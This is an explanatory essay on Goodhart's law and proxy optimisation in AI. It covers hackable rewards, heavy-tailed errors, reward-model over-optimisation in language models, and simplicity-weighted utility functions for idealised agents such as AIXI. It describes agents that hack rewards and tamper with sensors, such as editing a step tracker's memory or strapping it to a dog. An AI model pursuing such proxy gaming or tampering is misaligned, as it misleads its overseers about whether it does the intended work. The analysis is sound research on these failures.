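Yudkowsky combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and calls the result Goodhart's Curse. If an agent powerfully optimises a proxy U that its designers hoped would match V, it will tend to find cases where U is higher than V, because selecting for a high U also selects for a high discrepancy E between them. This selection effect comes from the optimizer's curse. Goodhart's law adds the idea that the error can be in the measure itself, not just in an estimate.

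The agent looks for outcomes with a high proxy score U, and U can be high because the true value V is high or because the error E is. The agent can therefore choose a bad outcome without wanting one or even knowing what V is. A more powerful agent searches more outcomes, so it can find smaller and stranger mistakes in U, and an idealised reasoner will find all of them.

Yudkowsky admits that nobody has worked out exactly when the curse applies. He compares two goals, human happiness (V) and the number of smiles (U). Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, so the best outcome for V also does fairly well on U. But the best outcome for U is a universe full of microscopic smiley faces, which contains no happiness. Testing U on happy people would not reveal this problem.

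### Wrong estimates, wrong targets and tampering

People often use Goodhart's name for three errors that need different repairs. Imagine an agent that plans someone's evenings.

In one case, the designers have somehow given the agent V itself, the real health benefit, but the agent has read a bad study and believes that an evening on the sofa is worth 9. This is a wrong estimate of the correct target, like those in Yudkowsky's ten-action example, and better evidence would correct it.

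In another case the designers tell the agent to maximise the tracker's reading. The agent correctly predicts that the dog will earn 15 points. The target is wrong, and better evidence only makes the agent more certain about the dog. Arbital makes the same distinction. As an agent learns more, its estimate approaches the formal target, but the gap between that target and V does not change. Yudkowsky extends the argument to agents that are unsure what their target is.

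The agent might also edit the tracker's memory so that it shows a million steps. This is tampering, where the agent corrupts the process that reports its score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats tampering as a special case of maximising a bad proxy, and calls the boundary between tampering and other cases imprecise. For example, if the target is the number on the tracker, putting it on the dog is a legitimate way to score, and the designers chose the wrong target. But if the target is the number of steps the owner takes, putting the tracker on the dog corrupts the sensor.

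Slepnev's agent has no sensor to corrupt because its goal is a formula. When it prefers files to paperclips, the error is therefore in the goal itself.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues wanted a precise test for whether a proxy is safe to optimise. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. Let J₁ be the average reward under the proxy and J₂ the average under the true reward. The pair is *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

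J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no two policies are related in this way, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks one clean room above two. But small changes in the owner's values can make an unhackable proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts every room as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen alone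 (worth 3).

These results assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also decide by tossing a coin, the proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable. Switching from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic only on heads raises the average proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the average value to the owner from 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If an agent may randomise freely, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof starts with a policy that is best under both functions and one that is worst under both. Mixing these in different proportions gives a scale from worst to best, and every other policy has a place on it under each function. If a policy's two places differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than the policy under one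 function and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable. In an unhackable pair, each policy must therefore have the same place under both functions. The result still holds when only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy are considered. But if the set of policies is finite, there is always some unhackable proxy that doesn't rank them exactly as the true reward does.

Hackability depends only on how U and V each rank policies, so unlike the discrepancy E, it doesn't require them to share a scale. It also doesn't measure how much harm a switch of policy does or how likely an agent is to make one. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though no robot is likely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

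A hackable proxy can be harmless for an idealised reasoner. The proxy that counts every room as 1 is hackable for the owner who values the kitchen at 3, but a robot with time for the whole house cleans all three rooms, which is the best outcome under both the proxy and the owner's values. The proxy causes trouble only if the robot has to choose between the kitchen and the other two rooms.

### When is an imperfect proxy a problem?

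Neth begins by doubting the whole diagnosis. Every proxy leaves something out, so an omission alone doesn't show that anyone should stop using a proxy. Proxies also let people make decisions when the real value is too hard to measure. Neth therefore uses Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 model to ask under what conditions maximising a proxy makes things worse.

In this model the world has several features, and resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. V depends on all the features, while U increases with some of them and does not depend on the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximising U reduces every feature outside U to its minimum. If any of these features were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a feature that raises U.

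Whether this is bad depends on the alternative. In Neth's example, the features are happiness, x, and beauty, y. V is x + y, and U is x alone. Neither feature can go below 0, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. In the best possible world, x and y are both about 3.32, so V is about 6.64. Maximising U leads to x at about 4.25 and y at 0, so V is about 4.25.

| Starting point | V at the start | V after maximising U | Change |
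|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |

The same proxy harms one world and slightly improves the other. Even in the world it harms, maximising U could be better than trying to maximise V if finding out what V is would lose more than the 2.4 points between 4.25 and 6.64.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a mathematical condition for when proxies fail. Neth finds it too weak to guarantee harm, since it holds in this example from either starting point, and also too strong, since it rules out every V with a lower bound. Neth suggests two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible world has at least some of an ignored feature, in which case maximising U never reaches the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if the present world has more than the minimum of some ignored feature, and every possible world with only the minimum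 of it is worse than the present one. Maximising U then leads to a worse world than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from the first.

The paper begins with Neth's doubt, and its conclusion supports the usual worry. Actual Balance comes close to assuming the result, since it states that losing a certain feature would be worse than the status quo, and the theorem then shows that the agent will remove that feature. But this gives people something definite to argue about, because anyone who defends a proxy has to claim either that the features it leaves out are expendable or that they don't compete with the features it includes.

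The model also helps to explain extremal failures. Even without noise, mistaken beliefs or adversaries, U and V can rise together at first and then diverge once the agent runs out of resources it can use without sacrificing anything else. Neth's results describe where optimisation ends but not how quickly it gets there, so a government that stops early may never reach the bad outcome. An idealised reasoner goes straight to the end. If its goal is m(x), the ignored features include everything that does not make x more probable, and it will sacrifice any that take up resources it could use for more copies of x.

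## When optimising a proxy harder helps and when it hurts

To see how V changes as an agent pushes U higher, theorists treat V and E as random quantities that vary across outcomes. Suppose an optimiser takes a large pool of possible outcomes, discards those whose proxy score U is below a threshold t, and picks one of the rest at random. Raising t means optimising harder, and an idealised reasoner raises it as far as possible.

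Since U = V + E, the outcomes that pass may have a high V, a high E or some of both. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that even an enormous E does no damage if it is the same for every outcome. The damage depends on how often E takes extreme values and on whether those values occur with a low V.

### Normally distributed errors

Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0, and that their variances are a and b. Then

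average V given U = u is a/(a + b) × u.

To derive this, we subtract kU from V. The remainder's covariance with U is a − k(a + b), which is zero when k = a/(a + b). Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so with this k the remainder averages 0 whatever U is, and the average of V given U is kU.

When V and E have equal variances, k is 1/2. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 outcomes has an average U of 4.6 and an average V of 2.3. The best of a million has an average U of 6.9 and an average V of 3.4. Average V is only half of average U, which is regressional Goodhart failure, but searching further always increases average V.

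V and E usually contribute about equally to a high U because extreme normal values are so rare. The density of a standard normal variable at x is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so the joint density is proportional to e^(−25) when V and E are both 5, and to e^(−50) when V is 0 and E is 10. Both pairs give a U of 10, but the first is about 70 billion times as likely.

U is less informative about V when U is high. The correlation between them is 0.71 in the whole pool but only 0.13 among outcomes with U above 10, because nearly all of those outcomes have a U just above 10, and small differences in U are weak evidence about V. The average V of these outcomes is still more than 5.

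### Heavy-tailed errors

The tail of a distribution is the probability that a variable X exceeds x, for large x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition, by which X is heavy-tailed if

e^(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every s > 0.

In other words, the tail falls more slowly than any exponential. Other distributions are light-tailed, including the normal and the exponential. A power law such as P(X > x) = x^(−3) is heavy-tailed. Doubling x always divides its tail probability by 8, whereas going from 5 to 10 divides the tail probability of a standard normal variable by about 4 × 10^16.

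Suppose half the outcomes in the pool are good (V = 1) and half are worthless (V = 0). The table gives the average V among outcomes with U above t, for three kinds of independent error: normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential with a mean of 1, and the power law x^(−3) for x above 1.

| Threshold t | Normal E | Exponential E | Power-law E |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
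| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

With the power-law error, a good outcome passes a threshold of 10 if E is above 9, which has a probability of 1/729. A worthless outcome passes only if E is above 10, which has a probability of 1/1,000. At a threshold of 100, the two probabilities differ by only 3%. The optimiser then rejects all but about one outcome in a million, and almost half of those it keeps are worthless. The power-law error has the smallest standard deviation of the three, so this problem can't be predicted from the standard deviation.

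In general, the share of passing outcomes with value v is proportional to the share of v in the pool multiplied by P(E > t − v). For the usual heavy-tailed distributions, the ratio of P(E > t − v) to P(E > t) approaches 1 as t grows, so the second factor stops depending on v and the passing outcomes have the same mix of values as the pool. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average V of the passing outcomes falls back to the pool's average if E is heavy-tailed and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though the agent still does as well as if it had chosen at random. If instead the tail of E falls faster than every exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without limit.

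If E is independent of V, selecting options with U above a threshold t can't push their average V below that of the pool. An option with V = v passes with probability P(E > t − v), which never decreases as v increases, so options with higher V are at least as likely to pass. Stronger selection can still lose an earlier gain in average V.

The gain can start to shrink early. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a case where V is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. They estimate that even if U and V have a correlation of 0.99 in the pool, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

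### Benign, weak and strong Goodhart

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort these cases by what happens as the threshold on U rises.

| Regime | Average V | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Approaches its maximum, and U stays correlated with V | V has a much heavier tail than E |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum, but the correlation fades to zero | V and E are normal, with equal variances |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | The exponential and power-law errors in the table above |
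| Strong | Approaches its minimum | E is largest where V is lowest |

Papers define "strong" and "weak" differently. In the 2024 paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a case strong when U and V become negatively correlated among the top scorers. The power-law column is strong by that definition. Good outcomes still slightly outnumber worthless ones at every high score, but the margin shrinks as the score rises, so average V falls slightly as U rises among the outcomes that pass. The same column is only weak by the 2025 definition, because V returns to its average of 0.5 instead of falling to 0.

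### Errors that depend on V

Real errors are seldom independent of V, so Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption. If V and E are jointly normal with covariance c, the average V among outcomes with U above a high threshold t is approximately

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × t.

Let V have a variance of 4 and E a variance of 1. With c = 0, V rises by 0.8 for each extra point of U. With c = 1 it rises by 0.71, and with c = −1 it rises by 1. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence leaves the normal case benign, provided that V varies more than E. If instead V has a variance of 1, E has a variance of 4 and c = −1.5, V falls by 0.25 for each extra point of U.

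Their example of over-optimisation combines a light-tailed V with a heavy-tailed E. V is exponential with a mean of 1, and E comes from V in two steps:

1. Draw a number Y above 1, whose excess over 1 is exponential with a mean of 1/V. A tiny V therefore makes a huge Y likely.
2. Set E = η × Y^(1/(b−1)), where η is the smallest possible error and b, which here is no longer a variance, controls the tail. A higher b gives a lighter tail.

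As t rises, the average V falls towards zero as (η/t)^(b−1). With η = 1 and t = 100, it is about 0.0001 for b = 3 and 0.000001 for b = 4, compared with 1 in the whole pool. The lighter tail (b = 4) is more harmful here because an error of 100 requires a Y of a million, rather than 10,000 when b = 3, and a Y that large usually occurs only where V is even closer to zero.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that V can fall without limit even when E averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V. In their example, the tail of E is slightly heavier at lower values of V, so extreme selection on the proxy favours those values. They also simulate a recommender system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 random settings, the proxy correlates at 0.8 with the true goal. The best setting scores 56,539 on the true goal, but the setting with the highest proxy score,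 61,099, scores only 986 on the true goal.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that V keeps growing either. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal, and E is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from outcomes with V between −1 and 1, because a large error is more likely than an equally large V. As the score rises, the average V of these outcomes approaches 1, because those near the top of the range need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but they are right that V stops growing.

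### Over-optimisation in trained reward models

Developers of language models often use a reward model as the proxy. This neural network learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed model in place of human judges to provide the true score. As they optimised harder against the proxy, the true score first rose and then declined. Kwa and colleagues later examined the tails of two open reward models. On 16,000 answers from a chat model, one model's scores were roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. Independent errors of that kind would not cause a decline, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error E depends on V.

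Newer experiments have found both steady gains and collapse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true judge and trained much smaller proxies on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The gain in true score grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K limits how far the optimised model may move from its original behaviour. Gains grow in the same way when someone uses noisy comparisons to pick the best of many normally distributed options. More data helps slowly, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which raises the maximum gain by a factor of 1.4. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), when a learned verifier picked the best of N answers, their true score peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048. With a verifier that checked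 answers by execution, the score rose steadily to 0.83.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude from the mathematical results that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can write down V, so nobody can measure the tail of E or find the point where more optimisation starts to hurt, and that E can grow in every direction that U leaves unconstrained. They therefore call for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI.

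The theorems don't establish this default. They cover particular families of distributions, and when E is heavy-tailed and independent of V, optimising harder only returns V to its average. The strong regime needs errors that are largest where V is low, which is plausible for many proxies but a further assumption. The same ignorance about E makes it hard to know where to set the limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) supports a limit with a different argument. It gives conditions under which a very capable agent with a fixed goal over outcomes does catastrophically badly unless its designer supplies an impractical amount of information about V. Under these conditions, an agent with the right amount of capability does well.

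### The tail of the universal distribution

The tail of m is heavier than that of any power law. If we read program outputs as whole numbers, a short loop can produce a tower of ten tens, 10^(10^(10^…)). If the program is 200 bits long, m gives this number a weight of at least 2^(−200), or about 6 × 10^(−61). A power law in which the probability of exceeding x is x^(−3) gives a smaller probability, 10^(−300), to exceeding even 10^100, which is far smaller than the tower.

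Under the universal distribution m, the probability of drawing a number above t falls more slowly than any computable function of t that decreases towards zero.

1. For each k, let N be the first number with f(N) below 2^(−k). A program can find N by computing f(1), f(2) and so on, and can then output N + 1.
2. The program contains the code for f, say c bits including the search, and a description of k, which takes about log k + 2 log log k bits.
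3. The weight of N + 1 is therefore at least about 2^(−c)/(k × (log k)²), and the chance of a number above N is at least as large.
4. f(N) is below 2^(−k), which shrinks much faster as k grows.

If c is 50 and k is 100, the weight is about 2 × 10^(−19), while f(N) is below 8 × 10^(−31). For large enough k, the inequality also holds at every t between one N and the next, so the tail of m eventually stays above f.

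Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, considers how far out the same tail must start for its total weight to fall below 2^(−n). That starting point grows faster than any computable function of n, much like the busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962 and which measure the largest output of halting machines of a given size. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives another route to the result, based on the fact that m is at least some constant multiple of each computable distribution. So no computable distribution has a tail that outweighs that of m by more than a constant factor.

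### Expected utilities that fail to converge

If utilities can grow faster than probabilities shrink, the sum that defines expected utility has no finite value. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that this is true of every unbounded computable utility function.

In de Blanc's model, an agent sends a number to an unknown environment, which returns another number, and the agent's utility depends on the number it gets back. Its hypotheses include every computable function that fits the data so far, and each has a probability above some positive computable bound. Weighting by program length satisfies this condition. The proof then has four steps:

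1. List all programs and let B(j) be the largest output among the first j. B overtakes every computable function infinitely often.
2. Turn the program with output B(j) into a hypothesis that reproduces all the data so far and then returns a number with a utility of at least B(j) in absolute value.
3. The probability of this hypothesis is at least 1/q(j), for some computable function q.
4. Since B(j) is at least q(j) infinitely often, infinitely many terms in the sum have an absolute value of 1 or more. Such a sum cannot converge.

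Collecting more data doesn't help, because these hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen and only differ from ordinary ones in what comes next.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that act repeatedly, as AIXI does, and have a utility function over everything they perceive. If a computable utility function has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. The agent then can't compare even pressing a button with leaving it alone.

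De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem, such as considering fewer hypotheses or making utility depend on something other than perceptions. Another is to use an uncomputable utility function, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of what the agent perceives, which is unbounded but supposedly has a finite expectation. The expectation is finite under the prior de Blanc uses as an illustration, which gives the i-th program a probability proportional to 2^(−i). But the weights fall much more slowly under m, and *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (2008) shows that the sum of K(s) × 2^(−K(s)) over all strings s diverges, so expected complexity is infinite.

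### Bounded utilities and equally heavy tails

The simplest fix is a bounded utility function. If U always lies between −100 and 100, the absolute values of the terms add up to at most 100, because the weights add up to at most 1. A short program can still specify an enormous number of paperclips, but past some point extra paperclips add almost nothing to U.

Slepnev's goal U = m(x) avoids the divergence because it always lies between 0 and 1. The agent can compare its options, but it still prefers computer files to steel paperclips. A bound also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/n for pressing a button at step n and 0 for never pressing it. Pressing it one step later is always better, so there is no best time to press it. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough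 in the future barely affect it.

Suppose V lies between 0 and 1 but the designers choose a computable U with no upper limit. E is then unbounded too. Every policy has a finite expected V, so an agent with the intended goal could compare policies, but an agent with the proxy can't. Ignoring all programs above a certain length would make the sums for expected U finite, but if the limit is high, the few programs that produce the largest values of U would determine almost everything the agent does.

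Capping U solves this when V is bounded, but introduces a different error when V is unbounded. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Profits are heavy-tailed, so if its designers cap the reward, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

A heavy-tailed E is also less alarming when V has an equally heavy tail. If V and E are independent and have the same distribution, they are equally likely to be responsible for a high U. The average V is then half of U, as long as the averages exist, just as in the normal case. But with normal distributions, V and E each supply about half of a high U, while with heavy tails one of them usually supplies nearly all of it, so about half of the top-scoring outcomes have a very high V and the rest have an ordinary one. If V has the heavier power-law tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that its correlation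 with U approaches 1 as selection tightens, so U becomes an excellent guide to V.

These results do not carry over directly to m. If V is computable and unbounded, a short program can search for an outcome whose V exceeds some enormous number, so the tail of V also falls more slowly than any computable rate. Expected V then diverges as well, so even an agent with the intended goal could not compare its options. V and E are also fixed functions of the same outcomes, so the independence assumption has no obvious justification. Whether a very high U comes from V or from E depends on which kind of outcome short programs can find more easily.

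## Does weighting a proxy by simplicity yield the intended values?

Short programs find computer files more easily than steel paperclips, so Slepnev's agent makes files. Few people would miss the paperclips. A designer with better intentions would choose a better string, such as a description of a brain in a happy state, and hope that the weighting does the rest. Let x be this happiness string, so that U = m(x). The case for expecting good results needs four premises:

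1. x occurs only where somebody is happy.
2. More weight on x means more happiness.
3. The weight of each occurrence matches how much the designers care about it.
4. Happiness is all that the designers value.

If all four premises are true, every happy moment raises U by as much as the designers care about it, and nothing else raises U, so U and V differ only in their units. *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* questions only the fourth. But the first three are also doubtful, and without them the agent may not even produce happiness.

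### An inscription counts as much as a happy brain

A program that reads x out of a simulated world outputs whatever bits are at the address it specifies. The weight it adds to x depends only on its length, so a program that reads x from an engraved steel plate adds as much as an equally long program that reads x from a living brain. The first premise therefore fails once anyone writes x down, as the designers do when they type it into the agent.

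Choosing the string more carefully doesn't help. A complete snapshot of a happy brain is too specific, like a detailed scan of a paperclip, and would match very little besides recordings of that moment. A short code that many happy brains share would cover more people, but short strings also turn up by chance. For example, any particular 20-bit string appears about eight times in a random megabyte.

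An engraved copy would still match every bit if the designers instead described a whole good world in detail, on the theory that only a good world could match. The agent wouldn't need to engrave the whole description. Suppose the good world's laws and starting conditions take 1,000 bits to write down, because they were chosen for comfort rather than elegance. Let x be the world's history up to some date. The program that directly simulates this world adds 2^(−1000) to the weight of x.

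Now suppose the agent carves those 1,000 bits on a monument in our world. Another program can then simulate our world (100 bits), read the monument (30 bits) and run what it finds there (say 20 bits). This program is 150 bits long, so the monument adds 2^(−150) to the weight of x, which is 2^850 times as much as the direct simulation adds. The agent can add this weight without making our own world any better.

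This is a causal Goodhart failure, like the tracker on the dog, because the agent produces the description without the happiness.

A defender can reply that a mind is just a pattern of information, so more weight on the pattern means more of the mind. UDASSA, a theory of this kind, combines the universal distribution with the "absolute self-selection assumption", under which you reason as if you were a moment of experience picked at random, with each moment's chance proportional to its weight. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* describes it as a model of the multiverse in which conscious beings are informational structures. If weight measures how much of a happy moment exists, the steel plate does add happiness, and the first premise is true by definition.

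But this reply works only for designers who would count the plate as a success. Most people who wanted a happier world would be appalled to get an engraved plate instead, and for them U and V differ as much as before.

### Looking at histories instead of strings

UDT's original kind of goal, a utility function over execution histories, can treat a plate and a brain differently because it doesn't look only at a program's output. One version is

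U = Σ 2^(−length of p) · R(history of p), summed over all programs p,

where R is a recogniser, a function that takes a complete history and returns the amount of happiness in it. If R counts only working brains, in which each state causes the next, the plate scores zero.

This deals with the plate but not the monument. The 150-bit program simulates our world, reads the monument and runs what it finds there, so its history includes the good world. R therefore counts everyone in that world, and the agent still gains by carving 1,000 bits instead of helping anyone nearby. The designers could avoid this by following Dai's original proposal more closely and summing only over a list of programs that represent candidate physical universes. Someone would then have to draw up the list and justify leaving out the 150-bit program.

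The designers also have to write R, and R has to work for every candidate physics. Slepnev proposed m(x) to avoid having to do this. Writing R is hard even within familiar physics. For example, a recording can play back a brain's states in the right order without any state causing the next, whereas in a computer simulation of the brain each state can cause the next. The designers need a theory of consciousness to decide which of these R should count, and if the theory is wrong, R is another proxy. The agent will look for whatever scores highly on R using the fewest resources, perhaps enormous numbers of the smallest brains that qualify.

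R also removes the addresses, because it counts all the happiness in a history equally. In an infinite world that count may be infinite, so R needs an upper limit for the agent to compare its options.

### A billion lives against one inscription

The second premise links weight to the amount of happiness. Suppose our world's laws take 100 bits to specify, and the agent can use its resources in one of two ways.

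| What the agent arranges | Length of each program | Weight this adds to x |
|---|---|---|
| 2^30 happy lives (about a billion), each at its own 150-bit address | 250 bits | 2^(−220) |
| One inscription of x at a 30-bit address | 130 bits | 2^(−130) |

The inscription adds 2^90 (about 10^27) times as much weight. To match it, the agent would need 2^120 (about 10^36) happy lives at 150-bit addresses.

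An agent with resources to spare would make the inscription and then look for other things to do, but it still wouldn't have much reason to create happy lives. At a 150-bit address, a life and an inscription add the same weight, but the life takes far more time and resources to produce.

The premise still fails if inscriptions are ruled out and only happy people count. One happy person at a landmark with a 30-bit address still adds 2^(−130), so the agent would still choose that person over the billion. The agent also doesn't need to make anyone happier. If somebody is already happy at a 150-bit address, a conspicuous tower beside the house might cut the address to 40 bits, which would multiply the weight of that person's happiness by 2^110.

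Critics of UDASSA point out that this could lead civilisations to compete wastefully. If several of them valued weight, each would want to build the biggest landmark in the universe, because "beside the biggest landmark" is a short description of a location. They could spend most of their resources on outbuilding one another.

Extra lives may add even less weight than the table suggests. The table gives each person a separate address of the same length, but perhaps the shortest way to find a happy person is to search the world's history for happy brains and stop at number n. By Hutter's bound for describing a number, person n then adds a weight roughly proportional to

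1/(n × (log n)²).

On this scale, person number 2 adds 0.5, while the billion people from number 2^30 to number 2^31 together add about 0.0007. The total stays below a fixed limit however many people there are, so a second happy planet hardly changes U.

The premise is right about the direction, because adding a happy person never reduces the weight of x if everything else stays the same. However, an optimiser has to choose between adding lives and shortening addresses, and the weights set the wrong trade-off between them. In a world where nobody arranges landmarks to suit x, the number of happy people might be a fair guide to the weight. When U is highest, nearly all of it comes from short addresses. This is an extremal Goodhart failure, and when the agent builds the tower, there is also a causal one.

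### Caring in proportion to weight

These objections assume that a person near a landmark matters no more than anybody else, which a defender can deny. If the designers care about each happy moment in proportion to its weight, then U makes exactly the right trade-offs, even when it ranks one person at a landmark above a billion elsewhere.

The idea that weights express care grew out of doubts about UDASSA. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed the theory on a mailing list and later gave it up in favour of UDT. *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* reprints two posts from 2007 in which Dai explains why. In one, a mad scientist has copied your mind into a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If it shows 0, the scientist makes 90 more copies of you. You then guess whether it shows 0, and a correct guess wins financial support for your family.

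Across the ten possible rolls there are 100 copies of you, and 91 of them exist if the die shows 0. The self-selection assumption therefore gives 0 a probability of 0.91. But all the copies guess alike, and "not 0" wins the money on nine of the ten rolls, so Dai would guess "not 0". The number of copies doesn't affect Dai's guess, because Dai cares about the weight of each outcome for the family. Dai concludes that such weights can express how much somebody cares about each outcome, and can therefore be subjective.

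A commenter doubted the figure of 0.91. A program needs extra bits to specify one copy among many, so under the universal distribution the copies would share the weight of their world instead of multiplying it. The numbered list of happy people has the same effect.

*I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (Benya, 2014) considers a multiverse that contains every mathematically possible world, all equally real. People in it could still behave normally if they cared most about simple places in simple worlds. Garrabrant, who devised the Goodhart taxonomy, defended this view in the comments. If each universe is an infinite tape of random bits, a program of length n begins a fraction 2^(−n) of all tapes. Somebody who cares about every tape equally will therefore give the program exactly that weight, so simplicity weighting is a form of equal treatment.

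Another argument for the view is that nobody can spread a finite amount of care evenly over infinitely many programs. At most 1,000 programs can each get a thousandth of the total, so very long programs have to get very little. But this argument doesn't support any particular rate of decline. It is consistent with caring equally about the first trillion programs and only then beginning to care less.

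Benya's own care declines more slowly than 2^(−n). In one example, everybody on Earth hears a voice from nowhere announce that they live in such a multiverse. If it takes 1,000 bits to specify this event, 2^(−n) weighting gives the world with the voice 2^(−1000) times the weight of an otherwise identical world without it. Benya cares somewhat less about the world with the voice, which is less orderly, but nowhere near that much less.

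In another of Benya's examples, somebody interferes with the Earth's history so that orchids never evolve. People still evolve and discover the same simple laws of physics, so they believe that they live in a simple world, but a program for their world has to include the interference. Benya uses this to show that people can't learn from physics experiments whether their own world is simple. The example also counts against the third premise, because if the interference takes 200 bits to describe, a life in the world without orchids gets 2^(−200) times the weight of the same life here, although the only difference for the person living it is that there are no orchids.

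Dai suggested in the comments why simplicity weights seem so reasonable. Human brains hold a finite amount of information, so however we distribute our care, the result can't be too different from some universal distribution. An agent that uses the universal distribution will therefore look sensible to us even though its values are wrong.

Another commenter objected that the same move could rescue any theory. Suppose every physically possible thing exists somewhere, and a man believes a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter. When telescopes find nothing, he can say he only cares about the copies of himself whose solar systems contain a teapot. Garrabrant agreed that there was no objective difference between this man's weighting and his own, but compared the matter to ethics, where he believes killing is wrong without objective proof.

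The view is easier to accept for weighting possible worlds than for weighting people within one. A designer who has to compare infinitely many possible universes needs *some* declining weights, and simplicity is a natural choice. A finite world doesn't require declining weights, and weighting its people by address would count some of them for more because they live near a landmark. Few designers want that, so the third premise is false for most of them.

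### A different reference machine reverses the ranking

Even a designer who actually cares in proportion to simplicity has to choose a reference machine. A second machine might describe the happy lives as briefly as the first but need 100 more bits for the inscription's address.

| Reference machine | A billion happy lives | One inscription | The agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 2^(−220) | 2^(−130) | the inscription, by a factor of 2^90 |
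| The second | 2^(−220) | 2^(−230) | the lives, by a factor of 2^10 |

The invariance theorem allows a difference of this size, and 100 bits are enough to decide what happens to a billion people.

The choice of machine can determine everything AIXI does. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this with two constructions in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. One is a machine on which every program begins with a key that has one bit for each step of AIXI's lifetime. AIXI's actions are also bits, and the machine flips an action wherever the key has a 1. The keys are all the same length, so they have equal weight, and every sequence of resulting actions is equally likely whatever AIXI does. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI has no reason to prefer one to another.

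The other construction makes AIXI follow any computable policy its designer likes. It gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as AIXI follows the policy and pays a reward of zero forever once AIXI departs from it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the argument goes as follows:

1. The weights of the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture of environments are in the ratio 1 to 0.01, so their probabilities are about 0.99 and 0.01.
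2. While AIXI obeys, both predict the same observations, so no evidence changes these probabilities.
3. If AIXI disobeys, it gets nothing in the punishing environment, so its expected reward is at most about 0.0099.
4. As long as obeying has an expected reward above 0.01, AIXI obeys.

AIXI never discovers that the punishment is imaginary, because it never takes the actions it expects to be punished for. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

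A similar trick works on an agent that maximises m(x). If a machine has a 5-bit program that runs the agent's algorithm and outputs x only if the algorithm returns *a*, then returning *a* adds 2^(−5), or 1/32, to the weight of x, while the inscription adds only 2^(−130). The agent will return *a* even if doing so makes nobody happier. No observation could correct the agent, because the program really is part of the sum that defines its goal.

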